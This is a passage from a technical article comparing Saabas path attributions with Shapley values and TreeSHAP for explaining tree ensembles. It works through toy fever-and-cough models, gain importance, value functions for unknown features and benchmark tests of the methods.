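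$$\frac{r}{2^{k-j}} - \frac{r}{2^{k-j+1}} = \frac{r}{2^{k-j+1}}$$

These credits add up to $r(1-2^{-k})$. The features all play the same part, so each one's Shapley value is $r(1-2^{-k})/k$. With five features and an output of 80, the baseline is 2.5 and there are 77.5 points to divide:

| Position on the path | Saabas value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
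| 3 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 5 (last split) | 40 | 15.5 |

The last split gets more than half of the credit and 16 times as much as the root. In this tree, each of the 31 non-empty sets of features has a piece of 2.5 points, which goes to the feature in the set that is split on last. Credit doubles from one split to the next because the number of sets in which the feature comes last also doubles, from one set for the root feature (the set that contains it alone) to all 16 sets that contain the fifth feature.

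Path attributions divide credit more unevenly when the features are rarer. If each of the $k$ features is present with probability $p$, the last split gets $p^{-(k-1)}$ times as much credit as the first. For five features, this ratio is about 1.5 when $p$ is 0.9 and 10,000 when $p$ is 0.1.

An OR rule behaves differently. Suppose a tree outputs 80 if the patient has a fever, a cough or both, and the baseline is 60. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever alone makes the output 80, so the root split on fever gets all 20 points and the lower split on cough gets none. The interaction is −20 because the two symptoms are partly redundant.

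Now suppose the tree outputs 80 if the patient has exactly one of the symptoms (XOR, or exclusive or). Half of the patients with a fever score 80, and so do half of those without one, so the average stays at 40 after the first test. For a patient with one symptom, the path-based attribution credits the last split with the full 40-point increase.

| Rule | Patient | Saabas: top, bottom | Shapley: each |
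|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both symptoms | 20, 40 | 30 |
| AND | neither | −20, 0 | −10 |
| OR | both symptoms | 20, 0 | 10 |
| OR | neither | −20, −40 | −30 |
| XOR | exactly one | 0, 40 | 20 |
| XOR | both or neither | 0, −40 | −20 |

A tutorial in the SHAP documentation fits small trees to the same three rules, with outputs of 0 and 1. When both features are present, it computes the same Shapley values on that scale: 0.375 per feature for AND, 0.125 for OR and −0.25 for XOR.

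Even in an AND tree, path attributions don't always favour the lower split. Half of the patients have no fever, so they fail the first test and the root split gets all of the credit. It is more accurate to warn that the lower split gets the whole interaction, whatever its sign.

The bias can average out when analysts rank features by the mean absolute size of their attributions over a dataset, as they often do. Under either method, this mean is 20 for both symptoms in Model A, and 25 for the cough and 20 for the fever in Model B. The averaged Saabas values therefore correctly rank the cough above the fever in Model B, even though the ranking is wrong for the patient with both symptoms. The same cancellation occurs in an AND of any length, because lower splits get larger credits but proportionally fewer inputs reach them. It doesn't occur in XOR, where the root feature gets 0 for every patient.

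### Saabas's remedy

In a follow-up post, *Random forest interpretation*, Saabas works through a two-level XOR tree and says that the root feature's contribution of 0 is incorrect and that both features should get equal credit. In effect, he applies the symmetry axiom and finds that his own method fails it.

His remedy, however, assigns the change at each node to the whole set of features that the path has tested so far. He calls this a joint contribution and doesn't split it among the features. In the XOR tree, the first feature alone gets 0 and the pair gets all the credit. Version 0.2 of treeinterpreter added this as an option.

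Saabas computes joint contributions on the Boston housing data, comparing two groups of homes with average predicted prices of about 21.9 and 17.9 (in thousands of dollars). About half of the difference, 2.03, is credited jointly to the number of rooms and a demographic variable. Another 0.69 is credited to the number of rooms alone, and 0.37 to rooms, the demographic variable and the crime rate together. The contributions go down to about 0.02 each, for sets of six features.

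This solves the XOR problem, but the attributions still depend on the order of splits. In Model A, the fever gets 20 and the pair gets 40. Half of those 40 points are an effect that the cough would have on its own, but the output doesn't show this. If the cough is at the root instead, it gets the 20, and the fever's separate effect is included in the pair's credit.

Lundberg and colleagues later introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate each feature's own effect from its interactions with other features. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, they give 20 points to the fever, 20 to the cough and 20 to the interaction. For a patient with one symptom in the XOR tree, they give 0 to each symptom and 40 to the interaction. Both approaches are more accurate but produce longer explanations, and a long list of feature sets is harder to use than one number per feature.

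### Gain importance

Gain, the most common measure of a feature's importance to a whole tree model, has the same weakness. It adds up the error reductions from the feature's splits, each weighted by the share of training examples that reach the node. Lundberg and colleagues describe it as the global parallel of the Saabas value, since gain credits the feature tested at each split with the change in error, while the Saabas value credits it with the change in expected output.

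If the training outcomes match the predictions exactly, the gain in Model A is 400 for the fever and 800 for the cough. In Model B, it is 800 for the fever and 625 for the cough. So the cough's gain also falls when its effect rises, and the cough ranks below the fever in the model where it matters more.

The link between the two measures is exact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved that for a regression tree grown on $n$ examples with outcomes $y_m$,

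$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} s_i(x_m)\, y_m$$

A feature's Saabas values average to zero over the training examples, so the average product of these values and the outcomes is their covariance. In Model A, the fever's Saabas values for the four kinds of patient are 20, 20, −20 and −20, and the outcomes are 80, 0, 0 and 0. The average product is 1,600/4 = 400, as expected.

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) give a second example of the reversal in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, this time with uncertain outcomes. They measure importance in bits of information. One input, $X_1$, provides 0.091 bits about outcome $Y_1$ on its own and 0.269 bits once we know the other input, $X_2$. It provides less about outcome $Y_2$, only 0.002 bits on its own and 0.243 bits once we know $X_2$. So $X_1$ is more informative about $Y_1$ whether or not we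 know $X_2$. But $X_1$ gets less credit for $Y_1$ (0.091 bits) than for $Y_2$ (0.243 bits), because a greedy tree tests it first for $Y_1$ and second for $Y_2$.

Li and colleagues' formula also reveals a problem unrelated to the order of splits. The same training examples determine both the splits and the score. A feature of pure noise will separate the outcomes a little by chance, so greedy software will sometimes split on it, and the gain from that split will add to the feature's importance score. Li and colleagues show that the expected bias can be larger in deep trees and in trees with small leaves. They reduce it by computing the covariance on out-of-bag examples, those left out of a tree's random resample. In their tests, this often improved the selection of relevant features by 5 to 10 per cent, as measured by AUC, a standard score for rankings.

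*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) points out that Saabas values suffer from the same double use of data. Averaging over orders would not fix this. If a tree has split on noise, its output depends on the noise, so a Shapley value computed from that output will also give the noise credit.

### When the methods agree

The two methods must agree whenever the order makes no difference. The simplest case is a tree with one split, which has only one feature to credit. Both methods add up over the trees of an ensemble, so they also agree on a boosted model made entirely of one-split trees, however many trees and features it has. (This assumes a value function that gives nothing to features a tree never tests, which is true of both of the ones TreeSHAP uses.)

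Path attributions and Shapley values also agree on additive functions of independent features. Let $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, where each $g_i$ depends on one feature. When feature $i$ becomes known, the expected output changes by $g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(x_i)]$, whichever other features are already known, so every order gives the same attributions, including the tree's. This holds even if the tree is deep and tests the same feature repeatedly, because each test changes only the expected value of that feature's term.

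That result depends on the symptoms being independent. Suppose each symptom adds 40 points with no interaction in the model, but 80 per cent of patients with a fever also have a cough, and vice versa. Each symptom is still present in half of the patients, so the baseline is 40. Learning that a patient has a fever raises the expected score to 72, because it also makes a cough likely. If the tree tests for fever first, a patient with both symptoms gets Saabas values of 32 for the fever and 8 for the cough. The Shapley values are 20 each if $v$ takes the correlation into account. This time the bias favours the top of the tree, because the first feature tested in a correlated group gets the credit for the information it shares with the others.

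### The random-tree theorem

Path attributions can match Shapley values even when features interact strongly, if the ensemble contains trees with different split orders. For example, in a forest where half the trees are Model A with one symptom at the root and half are Model A with the other at the root, each symptom's path attribution is 30.

Lundberg and colleagues generalise this by proving that, with yes-or-no features, the Saabas values of an infinite ensemble of totally random, fully grown trees equal the Shapley values. "Totally random" means that each node tests a feature chosen at random, without regard to the outcomes, and "fully grown" means that every path tests every feature.

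The proof uses the path of a single input $x$ through each tree. This path tests all $M$ features once, in some order, so the Saabas values for $x$ are the marginal effects for that order. The first feature is equally likely to be any of the $M$, the second any of the remaining $M-1$, and so on, so every order has probability $1/M!$. As the number of trees grows, the average of these values over the trees converges to the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

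Each assumption does some work:

- If the choice of tests isn't random, some orders are more common than others, and the result is a weighted average that need not satisfy symmetry.
- If the trees stop early, the features that a path doesn't reach get 0 from that tree. Stopping is harmless only when the remaining features could not have changed the output.
- If a feature is numerical, a path may need several tests to pin it down, and the node averages in between don't correspond to any coalition. Features with several categories are fine if a test sends each category down its own branch.
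- If the ensemble is finite, the values are only an estimate. In Model A, each random tree gives the cough 20 or 40 with equal probability, so with 100 trees the average typically misses 30 by about 1 point.

The node averages must also be the same expected outputs in every tree, so that the trees differ only in the order in which they reveal the features. Sutera and colleagues ensure this by assuming an infinitely large training sample. Trees grown on small random resamples have slightly different averages.

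Sutera and colleagues proved a matching result for gain. With categorical features, infinite data and infinitely many totally random trees, a feature's gain is its Shapley value in a game where $v(S)$ is the information that the features in $S$ provide about the outcome. They then define a local version for single predictions, which follows the input down each tree like the Saabas method but records the drop in uncertainty at each step instead of the change in the average. Under the same conditions, this is also a Shapley value, with

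$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid x_S)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the outcome $Y$, a measure of uncertainty, and $x_S$ stands for the input's values on the features in $S$. For regression, the variance can take the place of entropy.

The local measure and the Saabas value measure different things. In Model A, with variance as the measure, the variance is 1,200 before any test. Among patients with a fever, half score 80 and half score 0, so the variance rises to 1,600, and after the cough test it is 0. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever therefore gets −400 and the cough 1,600. The fever raised the expected score but made the outcome harder to predict. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom 600. If we instead keep the fever at the root and average over the four kinds of patient, we recover the gains of 400 and 800.

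Sutera and colleagues also explain what happens when the choice of tests isn't random. In an ordinary random forest, each split uses the best of several candidate features, so strong features can mask weaker ones that carry similar information, and the trees may rarely or never test the weaker ones. The measure still satisfies local accuracy and missingness, but it loses symmetry and consistency. It is also no longer a function of $v$, because the order of tests on one input's path depends on how well those tests separate other inputs. In Model B, for example, a patient with both symptoms gets 25 for the cough rather than 45 partly because of the scores of patients who have no fever.

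Building totally random trees just to get better attributions would often not be worthwhile. Sutera and colleagues note that with limited data, choosing among several features at each split can give more efficient estimates because it directs the splits to the features that matter most.

### Why boosted trees fall outside the theorem

Gradient boosting violates nearly every condition of the theorem. It builds trees greedily, the trees are usually shallow, and a numerical feature can appear several times on a path. In the preprint that introduced Models A and B, Lundberg and Lee explained a boosted model with 200 features and 300 trees of depth at most six, so no path could test more than six features.

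Adding trees doesn't help in boosting as it does in a random forest, because each boosted tree fits the errors of the earlier ones instead of making a fresh attempt at the same function. Suppose we run boosting on data that follow Model B exactly, starting from the average of 25. The first tree fits the remaining errors of 65, −15, −25 and −25, and tests the cough first. Boosting adds only a fraction of each tree, say a tenth, so the next errors are nine tenths as large and have the same pattern. The second tree and every later one therefore have the same tests in the same order. As the number of trees grows, the Saabas values approach 25 for the cough and 40 for the fever, the same values as in the single tree. With a forest of totally random trees on the same data, they would approach the Shapley values, 35 for the cough and 30 for the fever.

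Real boosted models are less uniform than this. Later trees often split on different features from earlier ones, and many users restrict each tree to a random subset of features, which mixes the orders somewhat. Ordinary random forests mix them more. These forests don't meet the theorem's conditions either, but *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (Loecher, 2021) found that their Saabas and SHAP values were extremely similar in practice.

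## How TreeSHAP works and where it still depends on the tree

Boosted trees don't average over orders by themselves, so computing Shapley values for them requires explicit averaging. TreeSHAP does this exactly, and fast enough that speed is now a weak reason to use Saabas values instead. But the most widely used version takes its value function from the tree, so when features are correlated, the order of the splits can still change the attributions.

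### The slow version

Lundberg and colleagues begin with a simple recursion that computes $v(S)$ for one set $S$ of known features. It starts at the root and applies one of three rules at each node $n$:

$$G(n) = \begin{cases} \text{the leaf's value} & \text{if } n \text{ is a leaf} \\ G(\text{the child on the input's path}) & \text{if } n \text{ tests a feature in } S \\ \dfrac{N_l\,G(l) + N_r\,G(r)}{N_l + N_r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

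Here $l$ and $r$ are the two children of $n$, and $N_l$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of training examples that reached them. The result at the root is $v(S)$. In Model A, the root tests for fever. If we know only that a patient has a cough, the recursion follows both branches of the fever test, which return 80 and 0, and averages them to 40.

One run visits at most the tree's $L$ leaves. The Shapley formula requires a run for each of the $2^M$ sets of features, so explaining all $M$ features in an ensemble of $T$ trees takes on the order of $TLM2^M$ steps.

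### Tracking sets by their size

TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and works out, for every leaf, what all the sets contribute together. Take a leaf with value $w$ and let $d$ be the number of different features on the path to it. Each of these features has two numbers:

- $z_j$ is the share of training examples that take the path's branch when they reach the test of feature $j$. If the path tests $j$ several times, $z_j$ is the product of these shares.
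- $o_j$ is 1 if the input passes every test of $j$ on the path, and 0 if it doesn't.

If feature $j$ is unknown, the recursion multiplies the leaf's weight by $z_j$. If it is known, the recursion multiplies the weight by $o_j$. Making feature $i$ known therefore changes the weight in proportion to $o_i - z_i$, and the leaf adds this amount to the feature's Shapley value:

$$w\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\; c_k$$

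The number $c_k$ is the total weight from all sets that contain exactly $k$ of the other $d-1$ features. The fraction depends only on the size of a set, so the algorithm doesn't need to know which features are in it. It can keep $d$ totals instead of $2^{d-1}$ separate weights. These totals are the coefficients of a polynomial, with $c_k$ the coefficient of $y^k$ in

$$\prod_{j \ne i} (z_j + o_j\, y).$$

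On the way down the tree, the algorithm multiplies in one factor for each new feature, a step Lundberg and colleagues call EXTEND. At a leaf, it removes each feature's factor in turn (UNWIND), which leaves the totals for the other features. If a path tests a feature a second time, the algorithm replaces the old factor with an updated one.

In Model A, only the leaf with value 80 matters, because the others are 0. For a patient with both symptoms, $z$ is 1/2 and $o$ is 1 for each symptom. To find the fever's share, we need only the cough's factor, $1/2 + y$, so $c_0 = 1/2$ and $c_1 = 1$. The fever gets

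$$80 \times \left(1 - \tfrac12\right) \times \left(\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1\right) = 30.$$

Each EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about $D$ steps, where $D$ is the depth of the tree. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds up to $D$ features, which takes up to about $D^2$ steps. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the running time is $O(TLD^2)$, which no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast algorithm against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

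For an ensemble of 1,000 full trees of depth 10 with 100 features, the formulas give these rough numbers of steps per prediction:

| Method | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recursion | $TLM2^M$ | $10^{38}$ |
| TreeSHAP | $TLD^2$ | $10^8$ |
| Saabas | $TD$ | $10^4$ |

### What is left of the speed argument for Saabas

The Saabas method follows a single path down each tree, so it takes about as much computation as the prediction itself. TreeSHAP visits every leaf, which in this example takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Before TreeSHAP, people had to estimate Shapley values by sampling, which was even slower. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for their 333-feature kidney disease dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time.

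Newer algorithms have narrowed the gap from the other side. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, compare several of them. Fast TreeSHAP (2022) has a version that removes one factor of $D$, but its preparation step grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP (2022) removes a factor of $D$ without that step, but suffers from rounding errors. TreeGrad-Shap (2026) avoids both problems by turning the sum over set sizes into an integral:

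$$w\,(o_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i} \left[(1-t)\,z_j + t\,o_j\right] dt$$

We can read $t$ as the probability that each of the other features is known. For the fever in Model A, the integral is 3/4, which gives 30 again. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, and a standard numerical integration rule computes its integral exactly from $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ well-chosen values of $t$.

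Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values are enough in practice, even for very deep trees, because any remaining error is smaller than the computer's rounding error. With a fixed eight values, the work per node no longer depends on depth. In their tests, the original TreeSHAP became numerically unstable beyond a depth of 32, while the new version remained accurate.

On 12 XGBoost models, the new version ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The housing model, with 1,000 trees and about 3,700 leaves per tree, took the longest to explain, at 7.7 seconds for 1,000 predictions instead of 29. For the four small models, with up to 100 trees of depth six, 1,000 explanations took between 2 and 21 milliseconds. XGBoost has adopted the code, and the shap package calls XGBoost's code when computing path-dependent values for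 XGBoost models, so many users get the speedup automatically.

Saabas values are still faster to compute, which could matter to a service that has to explain every prediction of a very large model under a tight time limit. For someone analysing a dataset, a wait of a few milliseconds per prediction is no reason to prefer them, so any argument for using them now has to be based on what they measure.

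### Three ways to treat an unknown feature

The recursion above is one of three common answers to the question of what a model outputs when only some features are known.

| Value function | Definition of $v(S)$ | How it treats unknown features |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | The recursion $G$ | Averages over both branches, using the training counts at each node |
| Interventional | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Fills them in from rows of a background dataset, whatever the known values are |
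| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Averages over cases that match the input on the known features |

Here $X$ is a random case from the population, $x_S$ is the input's values on the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the random case's values on the other features. Suppose we know that a patient is two years old but don't know their weight. The interventional version uses the weights of everyone in the background dataset, including adults, while the conditional version uses only the weights of two-year-olds.

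Lundberg and colleagues intended the path-dependent recursion to estimate the conditional version, but it does so poorly when features are correlated because it only partly updates its expectations. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and traces it to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the remaining ones. If all the features are independent, the three versions agree, apart from sampling error.

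TreeSHAP's interventional version compares the input with one background row at a time. If both would take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch; otherwise it explores both. At each leaf, it counts how many features had to come from the input and how many from the background row, and these counts determine the Shapley weight. With $R$ background rows, the running time is $O(TRL)$. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows.

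### Which one to use

Most of the debate has been about whether to use the conditional or interventional version. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. For example, if every measurement of a patient is unique in the dataset, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that patient, so $v$ equals the prediction as soon as one feature is known. Every feature then gets the same share, regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi give axioms for an alternative, Baseline Shapley, which replaces unknown features with the values of a single reference input.

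Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs 80 for patients with a fever and 0 for everyone else. Half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 40 per cent have both. For a patient with both symptoms, learning only that they have a cough raises the expected output from 40 to 64, because 80 per cent of patients with a cough have a fever. The conditional Shapley values are 28 for the fever and 12 for the cough, while the interventional values are 40 and 0.

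Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the interventional answer on causal grounds in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They argue that the way to find out what an input does to a model is to set that input and observe the output. Setting the cough column to "yes" doesn't give anyone a fever, so the other columns should keep their usual distribution.

Setting columns separately can create cases that never occur, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. The model's output for such cases may be meaningless because the model had no training examples like them. This is the main argument for conditional values in *shapr*. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a stronger argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But this approach requires estimating a different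 conditional distribution for each set of known features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to do this with large networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general, because interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. This distinction seems the best way to choose between them. A rejected loan applicant who asks which entries on the form lowered the score is asking about the model. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about mortality is asking about the data, so crediting an informative measurement that the model doesn't use is not a mistake.

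Neither argument supports the path-dependent version, but it is fast and needs no background dataset, since the tree already stores the counts.

### Model A with correlated symptoms

To see what the path-dependent version does, we can keep Model A the same and change the patients. The output is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Half of the patients have a fever and half have a cough, but now 40 per cent have both instead of 25. The baseline rises to 32, which leaves 48 points to divide for a patient with both symptoms.

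| Value function | Nothing known | Fever only known | Cough only known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever at the root | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 |
| Path-dependent, cough at the root | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 |
| Interventional | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Conditional | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 |

With fever at the root, the path-dependent version treats the two symptoms differently. If we know only that the patient has a fever, the recursion follows the fever branch and uses the counts there, where 80 per cent of patients also have a cough. This gives 64, the conditional answer. If we know only that the patient has a cough, the recursion still splits its weight equally at the fever test, although a cough makes a fever much more likely. This gives 40, the interventional answer. Knowing a feature's value therefore affects only the weights below that feature's test in the tree.

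The attributions follow from these values:

| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, fever at the root | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, cough at the root | 12 | 36 |
| Interventional Shapley | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional Shapley | 24 | 24 |
| Saabas, fever at the root | 32 | 16 |
| Saabas, cough at the root | 16 | 32 |

The two symptoms have the same role in the model and in the population, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP gives one of them three times as much credit as the other. Its split here is even less equal than the Saabas method's. Averaging over both orders doesn't remove the bias, because the bias is already in the values being averaged.

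The interventional and conditional attributions agree here, although their value functions differ, because both treat the two symptoms alike. (This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that these versions always give different Shapley values when features are dependent.) But for a patient with only a fever, the conditional values are 16 for the fever and −48 for the missing cough, while the interventional values are 4 and −36. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the conditional values if fever is at the root and the interventional values if cough is.

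### What consistency guarantees

Lundberg and colleagues say that TreeSHAP's exact Shapley values guarantee consistency, the axiom that a feature's share never falls unless its marginal effects fall. They define marginal effects by the value function, which the default algorithm computes by recursion through the tree. Reordering the tree's splits can change this function's values even if the model's output stays the same for every patient, and the axiom then doesn't constrain how the attributions change.

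Path-dependent TreeSHAP can therefore produce the same reversal that Lundberg and colleagues used against the Saabas method. Suppose that each symptom still occurs in half of the patients, but only 10 per cent have both. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP now credits 24 points to the fever and 48 to the cough in Model A, which has fever at the root. Model B adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, and greedy software puts the cough at its root.

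| Attribution of the cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 48 | 29 |
| Interventional Shapley | 36 | 41 |
| Conditional Shapley | 36 | 42.5 |
| Saabas | 64 | 13 |

The model relies more on the cough, but the cough's path-dependent TreeSHAP value falls by 19 points. The Saabas value falls by 51, so TreeSHAP reduces the problem in this example but doesn't remove it. The interventional and conditional values both rise, as they must, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the population.

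Users may not know which version they are getting. XGBoost's built-in SHAP values are path-dependent. The shap package defaults to the interventional version if the user supplies background data, and can use the path-dependent one if not. Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice. Readers need to know which version was used, and a report that mentions only "SHAP values" for a tree model doesn't tell them.

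### Proofs that equivalent trees can disagree

Other researchers have published proofs of the same dependence. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, ask whether attributions satisfy implementation invariance, the condition that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. They build two trees that compute one function of two features but test the features in opposite orders. In one region, which contains 27 per cent of the data, the output is 1 and the baseline is 1.74. Their parameters give these path-dependent values there:

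| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 at the root | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Feature 1 at the root | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The ranking of the features depends on which tree the software happened to build. Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that neither tree could be dismissed as clearly worse. The first split leaves a variance of about 0.160 in one tree and 0.158 in the other, so a slightly different sample of training data could produce either.

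*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which even the sign of a feature's attribution depends on the order of the splits. The function outputs 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Of 2,500 training examples, 500 have both features low, 1,500 have both high, and 250 fall into each of the mixed groups. For an input with both features low, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature 4.25 if the tree tests it first and −1.25 if the tree tests it second. The interventional value is 1.5 for both trees. Liu and colleagues also prove that the path-dependent values approach 4.25 and −1.25 as the sample grows, so more data doesn't remove the difference.

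Changing the value function doesn't remove the dependence on the tree if the new function also comes from the tree. In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) propose a value function called Eject, which follows the input's path until it meets an unknown feature and then returns the average at that node. Like Saabas values, Eject values are always 0 for features that the path doesn't test, which Campbell and colleagues consider desirable when explaining single predictions. In the original Model A, where the symptoms are independent, Eject gives 40 to the fever at the root and 20 to the cough, the opposite of the Saabas division. Filom and colleagues show that both Eject and the Saabas method fail implementation invariance.

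### How much it matters in practice

These examples use numbers chosen to show what can happen. Evidence from real data is mixed. Campbell and colleagues found that path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP results differed very little from each other compared with how much both differed from Eject.

Liu and colleagues found larger differences. They trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets and split each model's output into effects of single features and interactions. They measured the average size of the most important effects, once with the path-dependent recursion and once with an exact interventional calculation on all the data. In 33 datasets, at least one of these effects differed by more than 30 per cent. Limited data could explain part of the gap, since the recursion uses only the examples that reach each node, but an interventional calculation with just 100 background rows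 differed from the exact one by that much in only nine datasets.

One example is a model that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The interventional calculation gave being of prime working age a slightly positive interaction with being a husband, and an interaction close to zero or slightly negative with being a wife. The path-dependent recursion gave zero for both, so someone using it to check the model for differences between men and women could miss this one.

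The results from Campbell and colleagues are less reassuring than they look, because two methods can be closer to each other than to a third and still disagree about individual features. Liu and colleagues compared separate effects and interactions, and some of the differences they found may cancel when these are summed into SHAP values. Neither study shows how often the order of splits would change what a user concludes.

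Computing time is also becoming a weaker reason to accept the path-dependent version. Liu and colleagues timed the methods on 8,000 predictions of a small XGBoost model, with 8,000 background rows. The shap package's interventional algorithm took 295 seconds and the path-dependent one took 0.09 seconds. Their own algorithm, FastPD, produced exact interventional results in 1.26 seconds, though its running time grows quickly with tree depth. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the integral method to interventional values for trees and several other kinds of model, and lets users set a bound on the numerical error in advance.

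### Intervals around SHAP values

If small changes in the training data can change an attribution, one could report a range instead of a single number. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for trees that predict the probability of a class, by supposing that a few examples of unknown class are added to the leaves. If $n$ of a leaf's $N$ examples belong to the class and $m$ unknown ones are added, the leaf's probability can lie anywhere from $n/(N+m)$ to $(n+m)/(N+m)$. For a leaf with 20 of 60 examples in the class and one added example, the range is 20/61 to 21/61.

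For a fixed tree, every SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so a range for each leaf value gives a range for each attribution. The user chooses how many examples to add in total. The method either finds the most extreme attributions that any placement of those examples could produce or averages over random placements.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately keep the tree's structure and branch weights fixed. They have in mind settings such as medicine, where people have worked to understand a particular tree and don't want to replace it. Their intervals therefore measure uncertainty about the leaf values but not about the order of splits.

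In the correlated version of Model A, that omitted part is much larger. Suppose the tree has fever at the root and 1,000 training patients, and we read the score of 80 as a risk of 80 per cent. If we add ten patients of unknown status and use the path-dependent value function, which the method allows, the fever's attribution ranges from about 33.3 to 36.5 between the most extreme placements of those patients. If the same model has cough at the root instead, the fever's attribution is 12.

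## Computational tests of the two methods

Researchers compare the two methods by using their attributions for a task with a measurable result, such as grouping similar cases or finding the most influential feature. They test the methods indirectly because nobody knows the correct attribution for a prediction made by a thousand trees. SHAP's developers ran most of the early tests, and SHAP values usually performed better.

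### Clustering people by their attributions

In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues clustered people by their attributions instead of their data. Ordinary clustering needs some way to compare a year of age with a dollar of income. Attributions avoid this problem because they are all in the units of the model's output.

They trained an XGBoost model with 500 trees of depth up to six to predict from census data whether a person earns at least \$50,000. They explained its predictions for 2,000 people, then merged them step by step, from 2,000 groups of one to a single group. At each step they computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that the group averages account for. $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0 as the groups merge, and it falls later if the groups contain people with similar outputs. Groups based on SHAP values kept a higher $R^2$ than groups based on Saabas values.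 The same happened with a model that predicts cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 200 groups of genes.

Model A shows how this can happen. Three of its four kinds of patient score 0, and the patient with both symptoms scores 80. Measured by SHAP values, the patient with neither symptom is half as far from each of the other two zero-scoring patients as from the patient with both symptoms. The clustering therefore puts the three zero-scoring patients together, and two groups account for all of the variation in score. Measured by Saabas values, the patient with only a fever and the patient with both symptoms are equally far from the two patients without a fever. If the clustering then groups the patient with both symptoms with those two, the $R^2$ for two groups is only 0.11.

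This is an advantage for anyone who wants to cluster cases, but it isn't evidence that SHAP values divide the credit correctly. A method that always gave all the credit to the same arbitrary feature would do at least as well, because it would group cases by the model's output alone.

### Replacing one word in a tweet

Lundberg and colleagues also tested whether the methods could identify the most influential feature. They trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth up to 30 on 11,712 tweets about airlines, using 1,686 words as features, to predict sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For each of 2,928 other tweets, they used each method to pick the feature that lowered the score most, replaced that feature's value with its value in a random training tweet, and ran the model again. The score should rise if the choice was correct.

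SHAP values produced a larger total rise than Saabas values, gain, split counts or shuffling. The last three were at a disadvantage because they rank features for the whole dataset, so each gave the same word for every tweet. That word was "thank" for gain and shuffling, and "to" for split counts.

The comparison with Saabas values is fairer, but the test measures only one of the marginal effects that go into a Shapley value, the effect of a feature when all the others are already known. A method that needs no theory of credit, and just tries replacing each word in turn and picks the one with the largest average effect, would be hard to outperform.

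### Keep and remove tests

The 2019 benchmark by Lundberg and colleagues extends this idea from one feature to many. A "keep positive" test works as follows:

1. Rank the features of one input by how much the attribution method says they raised the output.
2. Keep a fraction of the features from the top of the ranking and hide the rest. Features with negative attributions always stay hidden.
3. Run the model and record the output.
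4. Repeat for eleven different fractions, and average the resulting curve over 100 inputs and ten models trained on different splits of the data.
5. Take the area under the curve as the score. A higher area is better, because a good ranking puts the features that raise the output first.

A "remove positive" test hides the top features instead, and the output should fall. Negative versions test the features that lowered the output. Absolute versions rank features by the size of their attributions, whatever the sign, and measure the model's accuracy rather than its output.

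We can run the simplest case on Model B for a patient with both symptoms, for whom the model outputs 90. We hide a symptom by replacing its value with values from random patients, half of whom have the symptom.

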